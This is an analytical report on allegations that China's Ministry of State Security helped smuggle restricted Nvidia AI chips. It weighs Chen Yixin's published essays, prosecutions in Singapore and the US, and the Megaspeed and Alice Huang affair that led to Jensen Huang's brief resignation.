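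Chen's essay does not show when the "counter-blockade" campaign began. According to the officials, the campaign was under way by November 2024, about seventeen months before Chen added that struggle to his published list. Chen also writes that the ministry updated its priorities in 2026 to include overcoming Western technology restrictions and obtaining key technologies. The ministry may have used the phrase internally for years before Chen published it. Or the team may have begun under another description, and the officials or the reporters may have applied the 2026 phrase to it afterwards.

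Official writers have since used "blockade" for more than export controls. On 13 November 2026, the People's Daily commentary *真正的领先，不惧开放共享* attacked an unnamed American company for reportedly telling some data-centre partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms, and called this a technological blockade in the name of national security. If the ministry uses the word in the same way, "counter-blockade" work could include helping a Chinese company rent computing power abroad, which was generally lawful when the commentary appeared.

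### The September 2026 article on AI

Chen's longest discussion of AI appeared on 13 September 2026 in 中国网信, a cyberspace policy magazine. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) introduced it as an article on governing AI and preventing its dangers under the new five-year plan. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) translates the opening, where Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition. Chen wants the state to treat AI as a strategic industry and mobilise resources nationwide for it, while keeping security as the minimum requirement.

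He then lists six risks. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, reproduces them in Chinese. The second risk is hacking. Chen sees two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the sign of a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and automated attackers fight automated defenders (AI对AI, "AI against AI"). He thinks some states and organisations can now find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks, which he sees as a serious danger to China's critical networks.

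Chen cites the models as a threat and does not argue that the ministry needs its own. Still, this passage suggests a plausible reason for the ministry to want computing power. A service that has to find the holes in Chinese networks before foreigners do would want strong models, and those need chips. But a reader could just as well conclude that China needs better patches.

The fourth risk comes closest to the subject of chips. Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using their lead in areas including "core computing power" (核心算力) to hold others back. He mentions company blacklists, technology controls, monopolies over standards and closed software, and complains that these countries strictly limit others' imports of advanced technology and equipment. This is an unfriendly description of American export controls. In the translated opening, Chen's general policy is "self-reliance and self-strengthening",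 which again points to domestic development.

The minister's list also covers many other concerns. Chen reports that Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and handled over 140 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). That traffic must take an enormous number of chips, but Chen cites the figures to show how widely AI has spread, and then warns about fake videos and political rumours. He also worries about Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign AI products.

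### How far the articles support Joske's reading

The articles partly support Joske's view that Chen is presenting AI rivalry with the United States as a long-term matter of the highest priority. Publication in Qiushi fits this view because party officials read it for guidance, and a minister who writes there is also telling his subordinates what to care about. The long-term framing fits too, since Chen has raised foreign technology restrictions every year since 2024 and ties his recent articles to a plan that lasts until 2030.

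"Highest" is more doubtful. In the April essay, Chen writes that defending political security, by which he means the party's hold on power, comes first (摆在首位). The counter-blockade struggle comes last of the six. Order isn't the only sign of priority in a party text, and in the same essay he calls high technology the front line and main battlefield of international competition. He also devoted an article to AI in September. Still, judging by the April essay alone, Chen's first concern was political security, and AI rivalry was one of several concerns below it.

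Chen also usually refers to the opponent only as "certain countries". In September, though, he names the two American models, and the context leaves little doubt that he means the United States.

Ministers tend to write about what interests their leader, and Xi is very interested in AI. Chen may be describing a real shift of people and money, or he may be claiming a role in a fashionable subject. Staffing and budget figures would show which, but the ministry does not publish them. Joske's reading is reasonable if it means that AI has become a higher priority for the ministry. It is weak evidence for the reported chip-smuggling team, because a ministry that made AI rivalry a high priority could focus on catching spies in Chinese laboratories without acquiring any foreign chips.

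### Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia chips

The Chinese state's treatment of the chips Nvidia makes for China seems inconsistent with wanting the company's chips badly enough to smuggle them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to control a device or extract data from it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, as Beijing pushed them towards Chinese chips.

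The newspaper's report on customs, a month later, is the hardest to reconcile with the smuggling claim. Officers at major ports had begun checking chip shipments more strictly, first to make sure companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-only products, and then to catch smuggled high-end chips as well. Customs was therefore apparently looking for the same goods that another part of the Chinese state was allegedly helping to bring in. Beijing was also still holding up H200s in Hong Kong in November 2026.

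On 23 April 2026, eight days after Chen's essay, the ministry publicised several cases of leaks from Chinese industry, including one in which a former chip engineer had passed production secrets to a foreign organisation. Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026) reports that the ministry also advised companies to control access to chips and servers more tightly, vet and trace their suppliers, and remove equipment that posed a risk. It warned in particular that equipment might arrive with spyware already installed.

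The notice, as Global Times reports it, does not mention Nvidia, but a company would find it hard to follow the notice while buying smuggled servers. Smugglers relabel the servers and pass them through front companies so that nobody can trace them, and everyone who handles them along the way has a chance to tamper with them. A cautious company would refuse such a server unless someone it trusted, perhaps the ministry, vouched for it.

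### Why a government might do both

The simplest explanation is that Beijing wants different chips for different purposes. Chinese chip designers need customers, and every H20 or H200 that Alibaba buys is an order a Chinese designer loses. Keeping these licensed chips out helps the Chinese industry grow, but it does nothing for a laboratory that needs Blackwell processors to train a leading model this year. A government could sensibly block the licensed chips and quietly help a few laboratories get Blackwells.

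A smaller operation would fit even more easily. Chinese engineers can learn how a processor works by taking it apart, and a few dozen would be enough for that. The ministry could get that many without affecting the market, and import policy would hardly matter.

The agencies may also be pursuing different goals. The internet regulator is responsible for security, customs officers for goods crossing the border, and Chen for secrets. A team that reports only to him might not tell the customs service what it is doing, and officers in Shenzhen could then seize a shipment that the ministry had arranged. The Central Science and Technology Commission exists partly to prevent such conflicts, but it can do so only for projects it knows about.

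Finally, the officials may have exaggerated the smuggling. If the team mainly spies on the chip industry and reports to Chinese designers and planners, its work would be consistent with Beijing's public discouragement of foreign chips, because the ministry would be helping to replace them.

Beijing's conduct makes a large state smuggling programme less likely, since it would be strange for a government to organise tens of thousands of illegal deliveries of chips it was turning away at the port. It is only weak evidence against a small programme for the best chips. Chen's articles and the import restrictions are little help in distinguishing a selective programme from one that hardly smuggles at all.

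Shipment records would help more. If the ministry were helping chosen laboratories get the best processors, investigators should find mostly Blackwell chips going to a short list of buyers. An operation to take chips apart would send a few units of many models to design companies and research institutes. Ordinary commercial smuggling would bring in whatever sold at the best price, for anyone who could pay.

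The timing of the trade would also be informative. Once Washington began licensing the H200, purely commercial smugglers should have lost interest in it wherever Chinese buyers could import it legally. If Beijing's own restrictions made it scarce, they would have kept smuggling it, but the ministry would have had little reason to help them violate Chinese policy.

The behaviour of Chinese customs would be more direct evidence, though harder to observe. If officers regularly seized H200s but let Blackwell servers through for the same few companies, they would probably be acting on instructions. If they seized both, and prosecutors charged the importers regardless of who they were, the ministry would seem much less likely to be protecting the smugglers.

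## How restricted chips reached Chinese buyers, and what court records show

Restricted Nvidia chips have kept reaching China since the controls began in October 2022. In five cases that became public between February 2025 and March 2026, prosecutors in Singapore and the United States charged 18 people and seven companies over the trade. The prosecutors have not publicly accused the Ministry of State Security of taking part in any of these cases. Chinese state bodies appear in the wider evidence as customers, mostly in procurement documents.

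### State-linked buyers and their tenders

For a New York Times article published on 4 August 2024, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public Chinese procurement documents for restricted Nvidia chips and the servers that would contain them. It identified 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought such chips after October 2022. Some were large universities and research laboratories. Several others were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. The list is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods.

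The C4ADS findings come from research, not a prosecution, and do not include a total value for the purchases. C4ADS found a possible route in trade records. A Vietnamese company appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips, and it sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The records do not establish that these were the same machines.

Procurement documents are better evidence of what a buyer wants than of what it received. If a military institute issues a tender inviting bids to supply H100s, it probably wants them. An award names the winning bidder, which has promised to supply the chips but may fail to find any, deliver a weaker chip, or use stock that entered China before the controls. Only an acceptance record or the machine itself would prove delivery, and outsiders can rarely get either from the army.

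Kondi's *Covert Compute* partly avoids this problem by also using trade and company records, but the routes it traces are still only probable. American official bodies are sometimes less careful. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has warned that China is using AI built on smuggled American components to modernise its military and develop nuclear weapons. Tenders and awards alone could not support such a strong claim.

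### The Singapore fraud case

On 27 February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged a Chinese national, Li Ming, and two Singaporeans, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, with fraud, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025). An anonymous tip had told the authorities that servers that might contain Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps further.

Wei, Woon and Jenny Lim held senior posts in the Aperia group of companies. The Singapore Police Force alleges in *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that his company would keep its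 servers and lease them to others.

Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026, by which time the police had looked into 22 people and companies, according to Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they charged four companies. On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, all still awaiting a verdict. They told a Singapore court in March 2025 that the transactions were worth about US$390 million.

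Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the alleged victims are the suppliers, who prosecutors say were lied to. A court can therefore convict without deciding where the servers ended up. Prosecutors allege that Li's servers went to Malaysia and then to a third destination they have not identified.

That destination has been hard to find. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Super Micro gave the police limited cooperation. Singapore asked the American authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and several times afterwards, but got little. The Justice Department may have been unwilling to share evidence while it prepared its own case against people at Super Micro. The ministry's *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026)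 says the department announced that case in March 2026 without having told Singapore whether anyone in Singapore was involved.

Li is also the main link between these charges and Megaspeed, the company where Alice Huang was a senior executive. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 21 November 2026 that he had been deeply involved in Megaspeed's activities and taken part in major decisions. He also had a role in other companies that traded Nvidia chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026). Li is on bail, and his lawyers declined to comment. The charges against him name several companies but not Megaspeed, according to The Hitavada.

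If the Journal is right, Li, who is accused of lying to get servers in 2023, helped run Megaspeed, and American officials suspect a senior executive there of working with the ministry. That justifies further investigation, but it doesn't show that the ministry was involved with Li's servers. Both governments are still investigating Megaspeed, and the American inquiry is now criminal, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Neither government has announced charges against the company.

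### Operation Gatekeeper

When the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025, it had already secured guilty pleas from Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global. They had admitted smuggling and unlawful export activities that October. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026.

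Prosecutors also charged two men who have not admitted wrongdoing. Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in New York, owned a technology company, and Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing-based IT company. Each allegedly conspired separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company to evade the export controls. In the complaint against Yuan, the US Department of Justice (2025) dates the conspiracy from 1 November 2023. Both men were in custody when the department announced the case.

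Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The department does not identify the senders, who may have been customers paying for goods, as expected in a commercial scheme. If the ministry financed any of the smuggling that has reached court, the bank records for those transfers are an obvious place to look for evidence.

### The New York indictment

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when a Manhattan court unsealed an indictment against three men connected to Super Micro, an American server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

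Prosecutors allege that the men directed executives of a South-East Asian company, which they call only "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* puts Company-1's purchases between 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. It says at least $510 million worth of the servers went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

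The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, though news reports often give it as the value of what was smuggled. Prosecutors have given a figure for goods reaching China only for those few weeks. They also say that "massive quantities" went to China over the life of the scheme, so the true figure is probably well above $510 million and could approach $2.5 billion.

The timing of the spring shipments may have a commercial explanation. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025 and would have made large exports to much of South-East Asia harder, so anyone with a front company there had good reason to ship as much as possible before that date. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

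Accounts differ on when the scheme began. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates it to about October 2023, while Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates it to about 2024. The men may have formed the plan in late 2023 and started selling the following year. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, is consistent with this because it dates the sales to Company-1 from about 2024 onward.

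Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. His plea is the first admission in the case. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April. Liaw still denied the charges after Sun's plea, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive maintains that the men deceived the company too.

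*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

### A common pattern, with exceptions

Most of these schemes used a false buyer in a country that could import the chips more easily, and the supplier never saw the real customer. Two smaller American cases also fit this pattern. In one, prosecutors in Florida charged four people, two of them American citizens, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allege that a sham property company in Tampa was a front for shipping chips through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Gerut, and investigators stopped two further shipments.

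In March 2026 the US Department of Justice also charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with trying to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Gerut describes two large orders that failed. The first, a $170 million order for 750 servers, failed because of a supplier's compliance checks.

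Gatekeeper is a partial exception. Some of its false buyers were supposedly in the United States, so on paper the chips weren't leaving the country.

The starting dates are close together. The alleged lies in Singapore and the conspiracy charged against Yuan both began in November 2023. The New York scheme may date from October, the month English placed the $170 million order. Washington tightened its chip rules that autumn, cutting off several Nvidia products that had been legal to sell to China. One would expect traders who saw a shortage coming to rush to smuggle chips straight afterwards.

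The officials say the ministry's campaign had begun by November 2024. By then, brokers had been working on large deals for about a year. The ministry may have been behind some of those deals from the beginning. But smuggling on this scale needed only customers with money and people willing to lie to a supplier, so the smuggling alone is not evidence of a state campaign.

### How many chips

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of 140,000. These figures come from a model, and the wide range reflects how uncertain they are.

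The court cases allow a rough check on the number of chips. The 750 servers in the failed order would have cost about $227,000 each, and a standard AI server holds eight chips. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers in the New York case would be about 2,250 servers with 18,000 chips. Newer servers cost more, so the same money would buy fewer chips. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in that case. If he meant the same $510 million worth, each server cost over $500,000 and there were fewer than 8,000 chips.

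If all $2.5 billion worth of Company-1's servers went to China, the same two prices give roughly 40,000 to 90,000 chips.

The other cases add much less. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, Gatekeeper involved about 5,000 chips, some of which never left the United States. The 917 servers in the charges against Shi would hold about 7,000 chips if all were standard AI servers, and the Florida case adds 400. Together, the prosecuted cases cover roughly 20,000 to 100,000 chips over about two years. The top of that range is below the think tank's median for 2024 alone. Either most smuggling never reaches a court, which seems likely, or the median is too high.

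Even the median is less than a quarter of the roughly 600,000 H200s that Beijing was holding up in Hong Kong in November 2026 and could have let in legally.

### Whether the papers name the ministry

The Justice Department's announcements of Gatekeeper and the New York case support 范's point that its public papers do not name the ministry. Neither announcement identifies any other Chinese state body as a buyer or organiser. The Singapore police do not mention one either, and Singapore's government says it did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage.

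| Case | Ministry named? | Chinese state body named? | Evidence about money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases found by C4ADS, 2024 | No | Yes, 12 state-affiliated buyers | No figures for what the sellers earned |
| Singapore, from February 2025 | No | No | Wei allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | No | No; two Chinese companies appear without names | More than $50 million in transfers from China, senders not identified |
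| New York, March 2026 | No | No | Prosecutors say the aim was sales and revenue |

The FBI's counter-intelligence division and the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section worked on the American cases. Export-control cases are part of that section's ordinary work, so their involvement does not mean that anyone suspected a spy.

Profit is enough to explain what the defendants allegedly did. Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan when the New York case became public and later director of national intelligence, said the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". In the Zheng case, Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch that called the business "lucrative" and promised millions in profit per order. Wei's alleged gains in Singapore went into a bungalow worth about S$55 million, which would fit a successful middleman.

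However, the profit motive that explains why Sun or Hsu would sell is weak evidence about who their customers were. An intelligence service that wanted chips would do well to hire people already in the business for money, since they would ask few questions. The public papers hardly describe the buyers, so they leave open whether a ministry officer was among them.

Prosecutors also have little need to describe them. To convict someone of an export offence, they have to show that controlled goods went to China without a licence and that the defendant knew what he was doing. An allegation about the ministry would give them something else difficult to prove, and might force them to reveal secret sources.

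US prosecutors do name Chinese state bodies when it is relevant to the case. In 2021 a federal jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer, of plotting to steal aviation secrets, and the Justice Department widely publicised that he worked for the ministry. The software company Cadence admitted in a July 2025 plea agreement that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university that the US government believes builds supercomputers for nuclear and military simulation.

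The ministry's absence from the chip cases is therefore only weak evidence against a large role. Suppose it was behind half of all large smuggling schemes, and prosecutors discovered and disclosed its role in a quarter of the schemes it backed. Each case would then have a one in eight chance of exposing the ministry, and there would be about an even chance that none of five cases did. If prosecutors disclosed its role in half of the schemes it backed, that chance would still be about one in four. Both disclosure rates are guesses.

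### Directing, assisting, tolerating and buying

"State-backed smuggling" can mean four quite different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

A state *directs* smuggling if its officers decide what to bring in, choose the people who do it, or pay for the operation. It *assists* if officials help with someone else's scheme, for instance with an introduction, a loan or a warning. It *tolerates* smuggling if officials know about it and could stop it but do not. A state merely *buys* if a public university or army institute pays a dealer for chips without asking how they arrived.

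There is good evidence that Chinese buyers bought restricted chips. C4ADS found a dozen state-affiliated customers in Chinese procurement documents. They were open about what they wanted and had little reason to hide it, because breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in China. Some purchases may have fallen through or been filled from old stock, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

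State money can also reach a data centre less directly. The Hitavada reports that the security firm Strider Technologies and The New York Times traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies linked to Alice Huang's family or business associates. Some of it paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The companies also had extensive but mostly indirect ties to state-owned defence contractors, though the research did not establish that the Chinese military had used the computing power. A government that pays for a data centre creates demand for chips, and it may prefer not to know how the operator meets that demand. Such funding is closer to buying chips than to helping smuggle them, unless officials knew that the chips would have to be smuggled and provided the money for that purpose.

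Whether China tolerated the smuggling is harder to judge. For the first few years it apparently made little effort to stop restricted chips at its ports, but most governments don't enforce another country's export controls. Singapore says openly that it does not, and this doesn't prove that it backs smugglers. Showing tolerance in a stronger sense would require evidence that Chinese smugglers broke Chinese law, for example by evading customs duties, and that officials knew and let them go. The stricter port checks that the Financial Times reported in October 2025 suggest that any tolerance had begun to shrink.

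The public court record contains no evidence that the ministry assisted or directed the smuggling. No defendant has admitted to dealing with a ministry officer, and no prosecutor has traced a payment to one. The evidence for either role comes from the officials who spoke to the Times. The wording in the summaries, "helps companies acquire and smuggle" chips, sounds more like assisting than directing. The officials' account and the court papers would both be consistent with a ministry that had made a few introductions.

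Liaw's trial in New York may provide better evidence. According to the US Department of Justice, the defendants exchanged messages with brokers about where in China the servers were to go, so investigators probably already know some of the delivery addresses, and the trial may make them public. New cases will take longer. David Rybicki, an export enforcement lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most such investigations take years, so one that began in 2026 may not produce an indictment until near the end of the decade.

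## The Nvidia scandal and the order of events

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspect of working for the Ministry of State Security. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, two days after the Times report on the ministry's chip campaign.

The officials behind that report say the campaign was under way by November 2024, about two years before the scandal became public. That timing doesn't show that the ministry created Megaspeed or placed Alice Huang there. Megaspeed was already buying chips in large numbers by then, and officials have not said publicly when the ministry allegedly recruited her.

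### How Megaspeed began

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road bought Alice Huang's cloud business, Osmanthus, in 2019, and the subsidiary split off and became Megaspeed in 2023, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as CEO of Nvidia*, based partly on Reuters reporting, gives a slightly different order, in which Alice Huang joined the subsidiary in 2023, before it split from 7Road.

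The date of the split could matter in court, but neither account gives the month. If the Bureau of Industry and Security is right about what its rules have required since 2023, Megaspeed needed a licence for advanced chips while 7Road owned it, but might not have needed one afterwards.

After the split, Megaspeed bought servers with Nvidia chips, rented out the computing power and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from zero to more than $294 million, according to Singapore corporate records cited in the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Huang resigns amid spy affair row* (2026).

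The Information reported that Megaspeed had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach Chinese businesses, while *Alice Huang* (Shum, 2026) puts the value of the chips behind the affair at $4.8 billion. The two figures may measure different things, since a company can arrange a shipment without buying the goods itself.

Renting computing power to Chinese customers from data centres abroad was generally lawful until the remote-access rule of November 2026, so Megaspeed's stated business was not an offence in itself. Investigators want to know whether the chips stayed where the company said they were.

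The Financial Times has traced the wider network to a commercial origin, using hundreds of filings and more than a dozen sources. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the findings in *Alice Huang chip network*. In March 2023 the US government put Inspur, one of Nvidia's largest server partners in China, on the Entity List. Some of Inspur's Chinese clients then turned to Century Huatong, a gaming group that had moved into data centres. People familiar with the plan told the newspaper that it was to use an offshore shell company presented as a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips. Megaspeed, which appeared in 2023, fits that description.

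If the Financial Times is right, Chinese companies had an ordinary reason to want something like Megaspeed in 2023, regardless of any interest from spies. The newspaper also reported that companies in the network did not necessarily know everything about it, so most of the people interviewed could have been unaware of any ministry role.

#### Founder or manager

On paper, Alice Huang joined Megaspeed when it was already a subsidiary and did not found it. The American rule that later blacklisted the company still lists "7Road International" as another name for it. Some accounts call Megaspeed her company, as if she had started it, while others describe her only as an executive.

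She ran Megaspeed and partly controlled it. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes her as the company's chief executive and chairperson at the time, and as "one of the key controllers". The Singapore police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. 7Road had bought Osmanthus from her four years earlier, so the subsidiary may have contained business she had built.

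Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive is now Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan.

### The investigations before the scandal

Two governments were looking into Megaspeed well before it became widely known. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring found signs that someone might be diverting sensitive chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month.

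Singapore's police and customs began a separate inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Singapore says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security inspected Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The police interviewed her the same day and took her passport.

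They kept it for eight months. In February 2026 they decided they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning, and she left on 26 February. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry started.

The suspicions became public in October 2025, when the press reported claims that Megaspeed was illicitly shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China. The company said in December that there was "no evidence" of such exports, according to the Associated Press. By then it had been on Nvidia's no-sell list for six months.

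It is unclear how hard American investigators worked on the case over the following year. According to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, the Times and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025. 吳 treats the joint statement by Commerce and the Justice Department as a rebuttal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a less suspicious explanation, that Commerce paused because the Justice Department asked it to.

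The joint statement is consistent with either version. It mentions the June 2025 inspection and then the Justice Department taking the lead, but it doesn't date the handover or describe any work since. Even if Commerce paused while the criminal inquiry continued, the departments could truthfully describe one unbroken investigation.

### From the first Times report to the resignation

On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset passing information to Beijing. According to the report, American agencies had her under surveillance and found that she had become close to Jensen Huang. The reporters relied mainly on people briefed on the surveillance, who spoke anonymously because the findings were classified. Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduces a long extract from the article.

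Besides Nvidia's technology, the officials were worried about Jensen Huang's regular talks with Donald Trump. Someone close to Huang might learn what the president thought about chip exports before a summit with Xi. The Times also reported that officials already suspected Alice Huang of helping China get around the chip controls.

These are separate suspicions about the same person. The intelligence agencies believed she was reporting on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Commerce suspected her company of diverting chips. An informant with access to Huang would have been valuable to Beijing even if every Megaspeed server had stayed in Malaysia, and her company could have smuggled chips without her being an informant.

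Nvidia replied that meeting customers was part of a chief executive's job and that customers such as Megaspeed received ordinary business information, not trade secrets. Megaspeed said its "current leadership" took the matter seriously and had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The extract from the first article links her only to Chinese intelligence in general. On 6 November the Times reported that the ministry had recruited her. Moon (2026) summarised the story the next day for Engadget, a technology news site, under the headline *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*. The headline states the officials' claim that she was a spy as fact and applies "reportedly" only to her recruitment.

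Trump announced on 8 November that the FBI was investigating. He also said that Huang had told him he had no idea she was a spy.

Huang resigned four days later. The day before, the Times reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. That relationship has no known connection with China, but it gave the board another reason to want him gone, so his resignation is weak evidence that the directors believed the espionage allegation. Nvidia said at the time that it had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or its own secrets, and that its inquiry would examine all available information.

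The Associated Press said on 12 November that it could not independently confirm the reports about the two relationships. Jensen Huang has since admitted to one of them, with Alice Huang. The agency relied on the Times for the claim that she was passing information to Beijing.

Beijing denies that she was a spy and calls the allegations "purely unsubstantiated", according to The Jerusalem Post.

Megaspeed's fuller statement, on the day of the resignation, was about export law. Tan wrote that the company took its obligations "extremely seriously" and was cooperating with the Bureau of Industry and Security. He said it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the law firm publishes its results, they should show how many of the chips Megaspeed bought are still in its data centres, but they would not show what Alice Huang told anyone.

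The main news accounts quote no statement from her on either the spying or the chips. Chinese corporate sources say she worked early in her career as a journalist at two state broadcasters, but reporters have found no public record of her at either.

### The $3.6 billion in government funding

On 20 November the Times reported that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had gone through companies linked to Alice Huang's family or business associates. The newspaper used corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, according to The Hitavada.

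The $3.6 billion figure covers money that passed through a group of companies, some of which belong to associates, so it does not mean that she or her relatives were paid that amount. The total could also count money twice if it moved between companies in the group. Outsiders cannot check this because Strider's analysis is confidential.

Much of the family's business history involves Shanghai Hexi, a private equity firm. In *Alice Huang's Rise*, Zhou (2026) traces the firm's move from share trading to gaming mergers, then to data centres and overseas computing, with 7Road and Century Huatong among the companies involved. The firm's founder, Kang Wei, is Alice Huang's husband, according to unconfirmed reports. She became its deputy general manager in the 2010s and also held a stake.

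Most of the links to defence contractors were indirect, and another Hexi investment that CNBC investigated shows how weak such links can be. In 2021 Hexi bought 27 per cent of a data-centre developer that owned 50.1 per cent of a company in Shenzhen. Hexi therefore indirectly held about 13.5 per cent of the Shenzhen company, and Alice Huang's own share was smaller. The company's main customer was Huawei's cloud business, but CNBC did not establish that the data centre used any Nvidia chips. Hexi sold its stake in 2024.

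Chinese loan records that Reuters reviewed contain a more direct link. According to China Money Network, companies tied to Alice Huang's family and associates had listed up to $270 million of AI servers and modules in a central-bank registry of equipment that secures loans or leases. An arm of AVIC, the state-backed aviation and defence group, had financed 128 of the servers, worth $57 million, and leased them to Century Litong, a computing company that is also an Nvidia partner. The lease is not evidence that AVIC or the army ran anything on the servers.

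The missing proof of military use is the most important gap in the 20 November report. The report covers state money and business connections, whereas proof of a military user would show the exact outcome the export controls are meant to prevent.

Reuters could not say whether the servers contained chips barred from export to China, or when and how they entered the country. One entry lists 128 servers with eight processors each, 1,024 in all, and a combined computing power of 989 petaflops, which is about 966 trillion operations a second for each processor. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both perform about 989 trillion at the usual 16-bit precision, so the servers probably held chips of that class.

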